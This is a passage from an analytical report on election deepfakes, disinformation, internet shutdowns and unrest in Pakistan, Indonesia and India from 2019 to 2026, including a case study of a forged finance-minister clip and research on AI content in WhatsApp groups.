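On the night of December 17, 2023, PTI ended a five-hour online rally with a speech in Khan's voice. The party could not hold public rallies, and censors had banned Khan from radio and television. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023) reports PTI's account that Khan sent out shorthand notes, lawyers turned them into a full script, and a voice-cloning tool read it aloud. A caption described the result as an "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". It drew more than 4.5 million views, although the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded about seven hours of restrictions on social media that night.

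PTI did the same after the election. According to Sloan (2024), in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, the cloned voice began, "My Pakistanis, you have made history." Freedom House's *Pakistan at the Polls* records that the party told the public Khan had approved both speeches, but that rests on the party's word. If he did, the speeches were closer to a statement read out by a spokesman than to a deepfake, since Khan meant what the voice said.

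The victory speech was inaccurate despite his approval. It claimed a two-thirds majority, which would be 176 of the 264 seats then declared. PTI-backed candidates had won 93, more than any party. PTI alleged that officials had falsified the results in 18 others, but adding all of those would have brought its total to only 111.

### The boycott that PTI never called

In an audio clip posted on X on February 7, Khan appeared to announce that PTI would boycott the election. The clip began with complaints the party was really making, such as the loss of its symbol and the arrests of its workers. One post with the clip had 172,200 views, according to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking site.

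Videos then appeared to show other PTI figures following his order. The clip of Basharat Raja, a candidate in Rawalpindi, used a genuine video that he had posted on February 1 about the harassment of his party. Soch Fact Check found that the two versions matched until 2 minutes and 28 seconds, when the voice changed and announced the boycott. For the Marwat video, someone put new audio over January 29 footage of him asking people to vote for a colleague. A Facebook profile named "Fact Check" shared it, and two posts on X drew nearly 600,000 views, according to Soch Fact Check. Samaa TV describes a similar video of Khan's legal spokesman. One caption said that five major candidates had now withdrawn, so each fake seemed to confirm the others.

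Not all of the misleading boycott calls used AI. A video reposted on TikTok seemed to show Khan's main rival, Nawaz Sharif, also calling for a boycott, but the footage was from 2007, according to Business Recorder's *Fractious Pakistan poll fertile ground for disinformation* (2024).

It is hard to say whether any of these clips kept people at home. Marwat won his seat with 117,988 votes. International IDEA puts turnout at 47.6%, down from 50.14% in 2018, but bombings and the loss of phone service could by themselves explain a drop of that size.

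### Telling an approved clone from a forged one

Khan's own use of a clone made the forgery easier to believe. In Bangladesh, a fact-checker had noticed that the voice in a withdrawal video was not the candidate's. In Pakistan, a slightly mechanical voice reading a script did not give the forgery away, because Khan's genuine messages sounded like that too. Pakistanis also knew by then that he could get messages out of prison. PTI's openness did not help forgers technically, since anyone could have cloned his voice from years of public speeches.

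Detection software could not settle the matter either. Gandhi (2024), in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls*, ran part of the boycott audio through a detector, which gave a 59% chance that it was AI-generated. Soch Fact Check could not test the audio and relied mainly on PTI's denial. Even a perfect detector would not have helped much more, because listeners needed to know whether Khan had authorized the words, and the detector would have flagged the approved speeches as well.

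That denial was accurate, and the party backed it with a video of Khan, recorded before his arrest, urging people to vote. But under the same arrangement, PTI could falsely call an approved speech a forgery if it became embarrassing, and nobody outside the party could prove otherwise. This would be a version of the liar's dividend, though there is no sign that PTI has done this.

In practice, listeners could check a clip only by seeing whether it had come from PTI's verified accounts. In February that mostly meant its X account, where fact-checkers looked first. The government blocked X ten days after the boycott clips appeared.

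### Three kinds of violence

Militants caused most of the deaths around the vote. On February 7, two bombings near candidates' offices in the southwestern province of Balochistan killed 28 people. The Islamic State group claimed responsibility. ACLED, an organization that records political violence, reports in *Election-related violence in Pakistan* (2024) that armed Baloch separatists who had called for a boycott attacked polling stations with grenades and explosives on polling day. In the northwestern province, attackers bombed a police van and then fired on it, killing five officers. The army counted 51 attacks and 12 deaths in the two provinces that day, according to The Express Tribune's *12 killed in polling day violence* (2024).

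Disputes over the results led to a second, smaller group of deaths. On February 9 police fired on a protest in Shangla, in the northwest, and killed two PTI workers aged 16 and 21, according to Dawn. The next day in North Waziristan, three people died when police shot at supporters of Mohsin Dawar, a former lawmaker from another party, who was also wounded. A senior official said police had fired into the air as the crowd tried to force its way into an election office, according to Arab News' *Three killed, ex-MNA among 12 injured in police shooting* (2024).

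The protesters had gathered over claims of rigging that they could not fully verify, but the claims had some support. The Commonwealth Observer Group's *Pakistan General Election* (2025) found discrepancies between polling stations' result forms and constituency totals, and concluded that some candidates may have won unlawfully. Because the claims were more than rumors and the police did the killing, these deaths do not fit the definition of rumor-driven violence.

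The third kind of violence is attacks driven by rumor, and no well-documented case is tied to the vote itself. Business Recorder mentions blasphemy smears during the campaign, which can be deadly in Pakistan, but no attack that resulted from one. Synthetic media has no documented role in any of the three kinds of violence. The fakes calling for a boycott appeared on February 7 and 8, when the militants' attacks were already well under way, and the protests that followed were about the vote count, not a boycott.

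### Polling day without phones

Mobile networks went down across Pakistan at about 7 a.m. on February 8, an hour before polls opened. The Internet Society (2024) recorded a 13-hour outage, and parts of Karachi had no signal until after midnight. Landline internet kept working. The interior ministry referred to recent attacks and said it had to deal with "potential threats".

In January the Sindh High Court, the top court of the southern province, had ordered uninterrupted internet until election day. It was hearing a complaint about nationwide disruptions on December 17, January 7 and January 20, all of which coincided with PTI's online events, according to Dawn. Three days before the vote, caretaker minister Murtaza Solangi said there would be no shutdown unless a district or province under threat asked for one, according to Digital Rights Monitor.

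The caretaker government had a legal argument for the phone shutdown. In 2018 the Islamabad High Court ruled that suspending phone service for security reasons was illegal outside a formal emergency, but the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2020. The chief election commissioner said that the security agencies had made the decision and that he would not interfere.

A phone shutdown can have a security purpose, because militants use phones to coordinate and sometimes to set off bombs. Attacks still took place on February 8, and nobody can say how many more there would have been with the phones on, because the government cut service everywhere and left no comparable districts with a signal. But a national shutdown seems to have been far broader than the threat. Dawn reported that the Pakistan Institute for Conflict and Security Studies counted 97 militant attacks in all of February, including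 one in Punjab, the most populous province, and five in Sindh.

The same count shows violence falling sharply after the vote. Balochistan had 50 attacks in the first eight days of February and seven in the remaining three weeks. Phones were working again for most of those three weeks, but the election the militants had been trying to disrupt was over.

Voters lost the text-message service that told them where to vote, and ride-hailing apps stopped working. Candidates could not reach their agents inside polling stations, according to Geo.tv's *Mobile, internet outage 'hampers' Pakistan elections*. The boycott fakes had already spread, and anyone without landline internet could no longer look up PTI's denials. Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation, warned that people could not check rumors of a nearby attack and would stay home to be safe.

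The shutdown also stopped polling stations from sending results electronically. FAFEN (2024), a network of Pakistani election observers, said this undermined years of reform meant to make the count transparent. International IDEA reports that people who rejected the results often cited the shutdown as a reason. It therefore probably added to the anger behind the protests at which police killed five people, though the long delay in the count might have led to protests anyway.

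### Fifteen months without X

The government blocked X on February 17, 2024. That day a senior official in Rawalpindi said he had helped manipulate the vote there, and PTI called for protests. The official later withdrew his statement. *Pakistan blocked Twitter/X* (Yachmeneva and Xynou, 2025) uses network measurements to date the end of the block to May 7, 2025.

Officials were slow to admit to blocking X. Lawyers challenging the block told the Sindh High Court that the telecom regulator had denied any closure until an interior ministry letter ordering it came to light. On February 21 the court told the regulator to restore access, according to JURIST's *Pakistan court orders authorities to restore access to social media platform X* (2024). The block continued, and in April the court's chief justice said the government had still not justified it and told the ministry to explain the letter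 or withdraw it.

The ministry defended the ban before another court in Islamabad, Dawn reported, citing confidential intelligence reports and "hostile elements" who wanted chaos. It also complained that X had no registered presence in Pakistan and had not acted on requests to block accounts criticizing the chief justice. The complaint about those accounts has nothing to do with preventing violence. In July the ministry repeated to the Sindh court that the ban was lawful, according to JURIST's *Pakistan tells Sindh High Court its ban on X was legitimate* (2024). In March 2025 a court in Lahore was still giving the government a "last chance" to explain itself, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *PAKISTAN* (2025).

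X became accessible again, without a court order, on the day India launched strikes on Pakistan. The timing was odd because the ban was meant to keep out dangerous falsehoods, and within days a deepfake that showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets was spreading on the platform. The most likely explanation is that the government wanted its own side of the conflict heard. Nukta notes that senior officials, including Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, had kept posting on X throughout the ban.

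Violence did not fall while X was blocked. Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan* reports that militant attacks increased during 2024 and blasphemy-related violence against religious minorities intensified. The block may have had no effect on either, since militants and mobs had other ways to communicate.

### The dress in Ichhra market

On February 25, 2024, a woman wearing a dress with Arabic lettering went shopping with her husband in Ichhra, a busy market area of Lahore. Some people decided the words were verses from the Quran. One of the words was "halwa", which means sweet or beautiful in Arabic. Urdu uses nearly the same alphabet, so people in the market could recognize the letters without understanding the words. The woman took refuge in a restaurant while people outside shouted for her to take the dress off, and some called for her death.

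The police did the following, in order:

1. They answered a call at about 1:10 p.m. and found around 300 people outside the restaurant.
2. Syeda Shehrbano Naqvi, an assistant superintendent, stood at the entrance and asked the crowd to trust the police. She promised to take the woman away and hold her responsible if she had broken the law.
3. Officers covered the woman in a black robe and headscarf.
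4. Naqvi put an arm around her and led her out while other officers linked arms to hold people back.
5. At the police station, they asked religious scholars to read the dress. The scholars found no Quranic verses.
6. They had the scholars say so on video.

Naqvi told the BBC that nobody at the scene had known what was written on the dress. She therefore offered the crowd a legal process instead of arguing about the text in the street. Clerics, whom the accusers were more likely to believe than a police officer, later corrected the mistake. The woman also apologized on video, though she had done nothing wrong.

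In June 2024, police in Madyan, a mountain town in the northwest, took a tourist to their station after he was accused of burning pages of the Quran. A mob stormed the building, dragged the man out, killed him and burned his body. One success and one failure are too few to show which of the steps in Lahore mattered most, but officers also have to be able to protect the person after the rescue.

### A rape allegation at a Lahore college

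In October 2024, posts on Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp said that a security guard had raped a student in the basement of a women's campus of Punjab College, a large private chain, and that the college was hiding it. Police detained a guard but said no victim had come forward. The family of the young woman the posts identified denied the story and said she had hurt herself in a fall at home.

Students who believed the claim protested on October 14 and clashed with police, and more than two dozen people were hurt. The provincial government suspended the campus's registration that day, before investigators had established anything, and people could easily take this as confirmation of the claim. The protests spread to other cities. A college guard died during the unrest in Gujrat, and police in Rawalpindi arrested about 380 people after crowds ransacked college buildings.

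An official committee concluded that no rape had taken place. The chief minister of Punjab, Maryam Nawaz, called the story a fabrication and blamed PTI. Many students distrusted both the college and the government, and some said that security-camera footage had disappeared. A claim that footage is missing can be as persuasive as a fake video, and it leaves fact-checkers with no recording to examine.

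The students said they gathered because of the allegation, so the evidence reaches the second grade, citation. Synthetic media played no known part. The closest thing to fabricated proof was a video of a woman who, police said, had posed as the victim's mother. The rumor spread without X, which had been blocked for eight months.

### The false-news offense

Three months later, parliament amended the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, the country's main law on online offenses, and President Asif Ali Zardari signed the change on January 29, 2025. The new section 26A makes it a crime to intentionally spread information online that a person knows, or has "reason to believe", is false and likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 2 million rupees (about $7,000), or both. The amendment also created special tribunals for social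 media cases, a cybercrime agency and a regulator that can order content removed.

The government argued that print and broadcast media already had regulators while social media had none. The information minister, Attaullah Tarar, said the law would protect professional journalists from people who spread fake news. Reporters walked out of the parliamentary press gallery when the lower house passed the bill, and the Pakistan Federal Union of Journalists called protests. They and Amnesty International objected that the wording was vague enough to apply to ordinary reporting.

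In February 2024 TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had already warned that the broad definitions of disinformation in Pakistan's earlier bills would let agencies remove content they disliked. Heinmaa and Schaible describe a 2022 measure that criminalized online defamation of the authorities, which the Islamabad High Court struck down within two months.

Whether a claim falls under the new offense depends on who decides that it is false, and when. The college rumor seems to fit, since it was probably untrue and people rioted, but a student who shared it on the first day could not have known it was untrue. The claims of rigging in February 2024 also brought crowds into the street, and officials called those claims false, but observers later found evidence that supported some of them.

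Authorities could already prosecute people over synthetic media without the amendment. Earlier in January 2025, investigators had arrested people under the existing law for sharing AI-made images showing Maryam Nawaz with the president of the United Arab Emirates.

The best-known cases since then have involved journalists and critics of the state, not people who set off mobs. In March 2025 the authorities arrested Farhan Mallick, who runs the online channel Raftar, and a week later Waheed Murad, an Islamabad reporter who said he had only quoted a politician's words. Both got bail. That summer, at the cybercrime agency's request, an Islamabad magistrate used an older section of the act to order 27 YouTube channels blocked, including PTI's. A higher court suspended the order for two of the journalists affected.

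In January 2026 a court in Islamabad convicted Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha, married human rights lawyers, over posts on X that criticized the military. It sentenced them to up to ten years in prison, mostly under sections older and harsher than 26A.

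## Indonesia: a calm election in February 2024 and looting in August 2025

Indonesia voted on February 14, 2024, six days after Pakistan. Its candidates used generative AI more openly than those in Bangladesh or Pakistan, and no riot followed. People had rioted in May 2019 after the previous presidential result, before such tools were widely available. In August 2025, with no national election due for more than three years, crowds looted the homes of five public officials. A false video about one of them, probably made with AI, had been circulating.

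### Jakarta after the 2019 result

President Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, won a second term in April 2019 with 55.5% of the vote. Prabowo Subianto, a former general who had also lost to him in 2014, took 44.5%. He alleged massive fraud and refused to accept the result. False stories gave his supporters reasons to believe him. In January, social media users had claimed that seven shipping containers of ballots pre-marked for Jokowi had arrived from China. When hundreds of exhausted poll workers died after the vote, people claimed they had been poisoned.

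The election commission announced the result early on May 21. Prabowo's supporters gathered that day outside the Jakarta headquarters of Bawaslu, the election supervisor. The protest was largely peaceful until nightfall, when groups of men began fighting the police. The fighting resumed the next night. The national human rights commission counted ten dead, most of them from gunshots. Police denied using live rounds, and the authorities never publicly established who had fired.

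During the riots, people shared genuine photographs of masked riot officers with captions claiming that China had sent them, but the officers were Indonesian. Mobs had attacked Chinese Indonesians in the same city in 1998, and the captions could have turned the crowd against them again, though no attack on that scale followed.

The protesters had come because of the fraud claim, so the evidence for a link reaches the second grade, citation. The Constitutional Court later rejected the claim. The riot may still have been partly organized, since police said they found envelopes of cash on some of the men they arrested.

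On May 22, after the first night of deaths, the government restricted the sending of photos and videos on WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, but not text messages. A second night of rioting followed before the streets calmed down. By then Prabowo had asked his supporters to go home and police had cleared the area, so it is impossible to tell what the restrictions contributed to the calm. Many people got around them with VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting from. The government lifted the restrictions on May 25.

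The limits also held back genuine evidence. One widely shared video showed officers beating a man in Kampung Bali, a neighborhood near the protest, and the police later punished officers for the beating.

### AI in the 2024 campaign

Prabowo ran again in 2024, this time with Jokowi's eldest son, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, as his running mate. The army had discharged Prabowo in 1998 over the kidnapping of activists. His campaign now presented him as "gemoy", or cuddly, using an AI-generated, chubby-cheeked cartoon that appeared on billboards and all over TikTok. The cartoon softened his reputation without deceiving anyone about what he looked like, so it was closer to the promotional uses that Daepp and colleagues found in India than to a forgery. The Constitutional Court nevertheless ruled in January 2025 that candidates may not campaign with pictures of themselves excessively altered with AI.

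The best-known deepfake of the campaign was also made to persuade. In January 2024 a senior politician from the Golkar party posted a video in which Suharto (or Soeharto), the dictator who ruled Indonesia for three decades, urged people to vote for the party's candidates. It drew more than 4.7 million views on X. Suharto died in 2008, and the politician said he had used AI, so few viewers can have thought the speech was real. Critics objected mainly to the video's flattering portrait of a dictator.

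Other items were meant to deceive. In a fake audio recording that spread in January, the leader of a party backing Anies Baswedan, one of Prabowo's two opponents, appeared to scold Anies in private. OECD's *Deepfake AI Video of President Jokowi Causes Public Misinformation in Indonesia* (2023) describes a video from before the campaign that appeared to show Jokowi giving a speech in Mandarin. It appealed to the same suspicion of China as the hoaxes of 2019. In December 2023 the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, said that generative AI had "contributed greatly" to information disorder, according to VOI.

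Mafindo, an Indonesian fact-checking organization, counted more than 1,200 political hoaxes in 2023, about twice as many as around the 2019 election. Part of that rise may reflect more checking, but there is no sign that Indonesians saw fewer false stories in 2024 than in 2019, though only the 2024 election was peaceful.

### Why nobody rioted in 2024

Officials and fact-checkers had prepared for trouble. The communications ministry searched social media for hoaxes and could order platforms to remove prohibited material within 24 hours, or four in urgent cases. Bawaslu monitored campaign content online. The national police ran a campaign called the "Nusantara Cooling System", in which officers met clerics, students and community leaders and spread messages about a peaceful vote. CekFakta, a coalition formed by Mafindo and two journalists' associations, checked viral claims and the presidential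 debates.

None of this was entirely new in 2024. The ministry's monitoring and the fact-checkers' coalition both dated from 2018. Bawaslu was already watching social media in 2019, and the police ran a calming task force before that year's vote, but people still rioted. The ministry, the police and the fact-checkers were also at work in August 2025, so their presence cannot easily explain why only 2024 was calm. They may have improved by 2024, but nobody compared provinces where the police campaign was busy with those where it was not.

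The ministry's own statistics don't help much. It counted 12,547 hoaxes between August 2018 and the end of 2023, or about 2,300 a year. *Indonesia Detects 1,674 Online Hoaxes Over the Past Year* (Raidi, 2025) reports a lower number for the twelve months that included the looting.

The political situation, on the other hand, had changed completely:

- **The margin.** Prabowo won 58.6% in the first round, nearly 34 points ahead of Anies. In 2019 the gap was 11 points.
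- **The losers.** In 2019 one defeated candidate had almost half the country behind him. In 2024 Anies and Ganjar Pranowo divided the remaining 41% between two camps with little in common.
- **The alliance.** Jokowi had made Prabowo his defense minister five months after the riots. By 2024 the president's son was on Prabowo's ticket.
- **The organizers.** In December 2020 the government banned the Islamic Defenders Front, a hard-line group whose members had marched against Ahok and later supported Prabowo.

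The alliance between Prabowo and the sitting president probably did the most to keep the election calm. Prabowo, whose refusal to accept defeat had brought people into the streets in 2019, had now won, and the president had no quarrel with him. The size of his victory also made it hard to claim that the vote had been stolen. Anies and Ganjar still alleged that the government had used its officials and food aid to help Prabowo, but the Constitutional Court rejected their case in April by five votes to three. Their supporters had a serious grievance and plenty of false material to feed it, but no leader called on them to fight.

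The subject of the anger had changed too. A team at Monash University's Data & Democracy Research Hub began monitoring hate speech in the campaign in September 2023. It found two main divisions, between rich and poor and between political dynasties and ordinary people, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Religion, which had drawn the crowds against Ahok, was not a main division. The team thinks this resentment built up through the elections and surfaced in August 2025.

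### What the finance minister said about teachers

On August 7, 2025, Finance Minister Sri Mulyani Indrawati spoke at a science and technology convention at the Bandung Institute of Technology. Two days later, Estherina (2025), in *Sri Mulyani on low teachers' salaries*, quoted her remarks from the university's recording. Sri Mulyani said that people on social media often complained that teachers and lecturers had low salaries, and that this was a challenge for the state's finances. She then asked whether the state should pay for everything or whether society should contribute.

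A clip in which she seemed to call teachers a burden on the state soon spread on TikTok, X, YouTube and WhatsApp. *Manifestasi Post Truth* (Marbun, 2025) quotes a longer version of the false sentence, in which teachers are a burden because they add no value to the economy. The clip distorted a question that many teachers already found insulting.

She denied it on Instagram on August 19, twelve days after the speech. Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) reports that she had also disabled comments. The denial was correct, but VOI's *The Real Burden Of The State Is Corruptors, Not Teachers* points out that neither she nor her ministry disowned what she had really said about teachers' pay. People who were angry about her real question had no reason to calm down when they learned that the next sentence was fake.

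Anger continued after the denial. The Monash team found that university professors were among those who had shared the clip. The team thought people accepted it because it fitted what they already believed about how the elite regarded them, so whether it was authentic seemed secondary.

### Splicing or AI?

The official accounts leave it unclear how the clip was made. Sri Mulyani called it the result of a deepfake, but also said that someone had spliced together parts of her speech, which can be done without AI. Her ministry's spokesman, Deni Surjantoro, described it as both a deepfake and an edited excerpt, according to the state news agency ANTARA (2025). Neither denial included a technical analysis.

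Many later descriptions of the clip as AI-made are based on those two statements. OECD's *Deepfake Video Falsely Portrays Indonesian Finance Minister, Spreads Misinformation* (2025) lists about a dozen Indonesian news items from August 20 to 22, several of which explain what a deepfake is because the minister had used the word. Marbun also relies on the official clarification. The most useful independent assessment is from Mafindo, which called the video a deepfake on August 27 and said it showed how easily fake content can set people against each other.

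The clip was false and probably a deepfake. Most likely, someone cut up real footage of the speech and used a synthetic voice to add words she had not spoken, which would make both official descriptions true. If the maker only rearranged words she had spoken, it was a cheapfake.

The distinction matters less here than it would for a picture generated from nothing, because the university had put the whole speech on YouTube and anyone could compare the clip with the original, however it was made. Few people watch a long budget presentation to check one sentence, but a fact-checker or a newspaper could have done it in an afternoon and published a correction alongside the recording well before August 19.

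### Five homes in one weekend

Protests began outside parliament in Jakarta on August 25 over a housing allowance of 50 million rupiah (about $3,000) a month for each lawmaker. On the night of August 28, an armored police vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old motorcycle taxi driver. *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian officials' homes as unrest escalates* (Suhenda, 2025) reports that nobody knew whether he was protesting or just happened to be there. Within hours, authentic phone footage of his death had circulated and the protests had spread to cities across the country.

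Over the weekend that followed, crowds broke into the homes of four lawmakers and the finance minister.

| Official | What had angered people | Known false item | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Sahroni | Called people who wanted parliament dissolved "the dumbest people in the world" | None | Saturday, August 30 |
| Surya Utama ("Uya Kuya") | Danced at a parliamentary session on August 15 | Old dance clip with an invented caption about the allowance | Saturday evening |
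| Eko Hendro Purnomo | Danced at the same session | None | Saturday evening |
| Nafa Urbach | Defended the allowance | None | Early Sunday |
| Sri Mulyani | Asked whether the state alone should pay teachers | The "burden" clip | Early Sunday |

AFP's *Indonesian finance minister's home looted as protest anger grows* (2025) quotes a neighbor who said looters came to Sri Mulyani's house in two waves. The first arrived on dozens of motorcycles carrying two or three people each, and the second numbered about 150. They took a television, clothes, plates and bowls. Sri Mulyani was not at home.

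The clip had been circulating for about two weeks before the attack, so the case clearly meets the first grade of evidence. The evidence that attackers or investigators cited the clip is weaker. Suhenda attributes the backlash against her to the clip and her genuine remarks together, and Modern Diplomacy's *Deepfakes and the Fragility of Democracy* (2025), an opinion article by someone who was in Indonesia at the time, treats the clip as the start of a chain of events that ended in the attack. Neither quotes a looter or an investigator who gave the clip as a reason. The nine arrests that Suhenda reports concerned Surya's house, not hers.

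The clip probably wasn't the cause of the looting in general, since crowds also robbed three lawmakers who were not the subject of any known fake. Their genuine words and dances were enough to provoke the crowds. The timing also counts against the clip. Nobody attacked Sri Mulyani's house in the two weeks after it appeared, but looters came within three days of the death of the driver, Affan. The Monash team analyzed 13,780 original posts from the protest period and found that anger peaked on August 28 to 30. The sample doesn't show how angry people were when the clip first spread, but the peak fits Affan's death far better than the clip's appearance.

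The clip may still have helped make her a target. She was the only cabinet minister among the five, and the housing allowance was for members of parliament, so the allowance alone does not explain why looters targeted her along with the lawmakers. The clip could explain it, but so could her real remarks or her job, since the finance minister is an obvious person to blame when people feel poor. Location may also have contributed, because Nafa's house is in the same suburb, Bintaro, and looters entered both houses at around the same time. The clip probably made the attack on her somewhat more likely, but the wave of looting would almost certainly have happened without it.

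Tempo's *Problems remaining after the looting of Sri Mulyani's residence* (2025) blames the unrest on layoffs, falling purchasing power and government spending that addressed neither. According to the editorial, share prices fell on the Monday after the looting, amid reports that Sri Mulyani wanted to resign. Prabowo replaced her a week later.

In the eastern city of Makassar on August 29, a crowd beat to death Rusdamdiansyah, another motorcycle taxi driver, because people took him for an intelligence agent. It was the clearest rumor-driven killing of those days, and it involved no clip. The crowd acted on suspicion formed on the spot, as Indian crowds did in 2018 when they accused strangers of kidnapping.

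### Hoax lists, live video and home addresses

The communications ministry, renamed Komdigi in 2024, publishes a daily list of hoaxes. Komdigi's *21 Agustus 2025 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2025) has six items. Five of them repeat fact-checkers' verdicts, and the sixth repeats a warning from the central bank about a forged letter. Only one item was described as using AI, for a synthetic voice in a video that claimed the government was returning seized gambling money to the people.

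Komdigi's hoax lists also came out late. On August 25 protesters stayed outside the parliament building, but a Facebook video claimed that they had broken in. The newspaper Kompas debunked the claim the next afternoon, and Komdigi's *27 Agustus 2025 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2025) repeated the correction a day later. Another video seemed to show Prabowo meeting the student demonstrators. Komdigi's *28 Agustus 2025 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2025) explains that it came from his visit to a primary school in Bogor on May 2, again citing Kompas's check from the day before. Both claims could have drawn people to parliament or kept them there, but the ministry's warnings added only official confirmation to Kompas's checks and came after the events of August 25 were over.

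In the most visible step by a platform, TikTok switched off live video in Indonesia, one of its largest markets, for a few days from August 30. The company called this a voluntary measure to keep the app safe and civil. But the government had called in TikTok and Meta that week to demand stricter moderation, so TikTok was under some pressure.

Suspending live video makes more sense than suspending a whole network, because live video can draw people to a place while something is happening there. But looters entered the two houses in Bintaro after TikTok had announced the suspension. The unrest faded in the first days of September, but it is hard to tell whether the suspension helped, because much else happened at the same time. On August 31 Prabowo announced that parliament would cut lawmakers' allowances, and ordered the police and army to act firmly against looters. The four lawmakers' parties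 suspended them from their seats. Some protesters also used live video to record the police, and many small traders used it to sell their goods.

In October, a month after the violence had ended, the government temporarily suspended TikTok's registration because the company had not handed over complete data on live broadcasts from August 25 to 30. The app kept working. Officials wanted the data to investigate whether accounts linked to online gambling had made money from streaming the protests, and they restored the registration once TikTok supplied it.

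Suhenda's account suggests a more precise target for moderation. On the Saturday, after the attack on Sahroni's house, some users began sharing the home addresses of Surya, Eko and Nafa. Crowds reached two of the houses that evening and the third before dawn. The three lawmakers' video apologies that night did not stop them. With crowds already on the move, posting the addresses amounted to a call to gather, and it came hours rather than weeks before the break-ins. Large platforms already forbid publishing private addresses, and a moderator can enforce such a rule without deciding whether a claim is true or a video is synthetic. A moderator would still have had to act within an hour or two, and could not have removed addresses that people passed on through WhatsApp.

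Police also pursued people over their posts, arresting several social media users for allegedly encouraging attacks and charging Delpedro Marhaen, the director of the human rights group Lokataru, with incitement. Charging someone who had published a lawmaker's address during the looting would be easy to justify, but prosecuting an activist for supporting protests is much harder to defend, and it discouraged people who might have helped to keep them peaceful. The Monash team found that angry posts gave way to more hopeful and neutral messages once activists began circulating a list of concrete demands, known as "17+8". This happened on the same networks that had carried the calls to disband parliament.

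### Preparing for 2029

Scammers have since made steadier use of deepfakes of politicians. AFP's *Indonesians swindled by scams using president deepfakes* describes a fabricated TikTok video of Prabowo handing out financial aid that had 7.5 million views, far more than the Suharto clip. Aribowo Sasmito, a co-founder of Mafindo, said his team kept finding new scams of this kind.

The next national election is due in 2029. In September 2026 a small party, Perindo, called for earlier detection of AI-assisted hoaxes (Okezone, *Hoaks Semakin Canggih di Era AI, Partai Perindo Dorong Deteksi Dini*, 2026). Bawaslu was by then training its staff to recognize deepfakes, but one of its commissioners, Lolly Suhenty, said they needed clear rules before they could supervise AI content (Wisesa, *Pemilu 2029 Rawan Deepfake, Bawaslu Bekali Jajaran Pengawasan AI*, 2026). The general election law, passed in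 2017, does not mention AI.

In November 2026 TikTok introduced a tool that helps politicians and well-known creators find and report AI-made videos of themselves, according to *TikTok Luncurkan Fitur Deteksi Deepfake untuk Politisi dan Figur Publik* (Jumali, 2026). The tool could speed up the removal of copies and might have let Sri Mulyani deny the clip some days earlier, but she had already found and denounced it twelve days before looters entered her house.

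## India, April to June 2024: deepfakes, old footage and the three-hour removal order

India voted in seven phases between April 19 and June 1, 2024, and counted the votes on June 4. Prime Minister Narendra Modi won a third term, although his party, the BJP, lost its majority and had to rely on allies. Commentators had called the vote India's first AI election. Researchers could test that claim better in India than in the other three countries because hundreds, and later thousands, of Indians let them copy content from their WhatsApp groups.

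### Viral messages from three villages

Researchers can see a private WhatsApp group only if one of its members shows it to them. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes a way to get that access. Field workers recruit participants in person and pay them. Each participant scans a code that links their account to the researchers' software, much as they would link WhatsApp to a laptop. Every night, the software copies messages from the participant's larger groups, but not from one-on-one chats. Automated tools remove names and phone numbers before the messages are stored, and the field workers never see the messages.

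In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella analyzed more than a million items that about 400 people in three villages had donated from over 1,000 WhatsApp groups. Garimella checked by hand about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had labeled "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, and found that fewer than a dozen, about half of one percent, were AI-made. In 2024 Garimella and Chauchard published a related article in *Nature*, based on about two million messages. They examined 1,858 viral messages by hand and again found very little AI-made material.

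Most of the dozen items were fairly harmless, such as pictures of a futuristic railway station that people passed off as the new one in Ayodhya. One was closer to the material that circulates before riots. It was a video of a muscular Hindu monk, animated with lip-syncing software, making hateful remarks about Muslims and the wrongs of past Muslim rulers.

Checking by eye misses good fakes, so the count is a minimum. Garimella found no AI-written messages and accepts that this may only be because they are hard to recognize. Only a very large error would change the conclusion about pictures and videos. If he had missed nine AI-made items for every one he spotted, they would still have made up less than 6% of the viral sample.

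The sample is a bigger problem. It is not representative, dates from half a year before the campaign, and includes only messages that still carried WhatsApp's viral label. It also leaves out the small groups in which a neighbor might pass on a warning about kidnappers.

Nemani and Garimella analyzed a much larger sample from the election itself in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*. Between April and September 2024, 3,127 people in 100 places across Uttar Pradesh donated 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups, only about a tenth of them political. The researchers labeled messages for falsehood, hate and caste hostility, among other things, but not for whether AI had made them. Videos about politics and violence were more likely to carry the viral label, at 10% and 24% respectively, compared with about 1% of all messages.

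The violent material included road accidents, local fights and raw news footage, so anyone who wanted a frightening clip could take a real one that was already spreading and give it a new caption. Debunking did little to stop this. Garimella told Context that fact-checkers had already dealt with 40% of the viral content people were forwarding.

### A tipline for suspected deepfakes

In March 2024, less than a month before the first phase of voting, an alliance of Indian fact-checkers opened a WhatsApp tipline for audio and video that people suspected was AI-made. Earlier Indian tiplines had accepted any doubtful claim. *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024) describes how the alliance's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which Raina heads, handled each file. Staff ran it through several detection tools. If at least three indicated AI, they sent the file to forensic experts, then published a report and sent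 it to the person who had submitted the file.

By August the unit had reviewed hundreds of files. Raina gives no percentage for AI, but said during the campaign that most of what people had flagged was made with simple editing, according to BusinessWorld's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. The unit had asked specifically for suspected AI, so AI's share of false clips in general was probably even lower.

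The count also depends on definitions. Raina reports seeing few deepfakes but many videos that paired a synthetic voice with ordinary pictures, which he calls cheapfakes. Most people would probably say that the voice was the part that mattered, and AI had made it. Detection tools also struggled with these voices, particularly under music or background noise. A few hundred files is far fewer than PROTO's general tipline received during the 2019 election.

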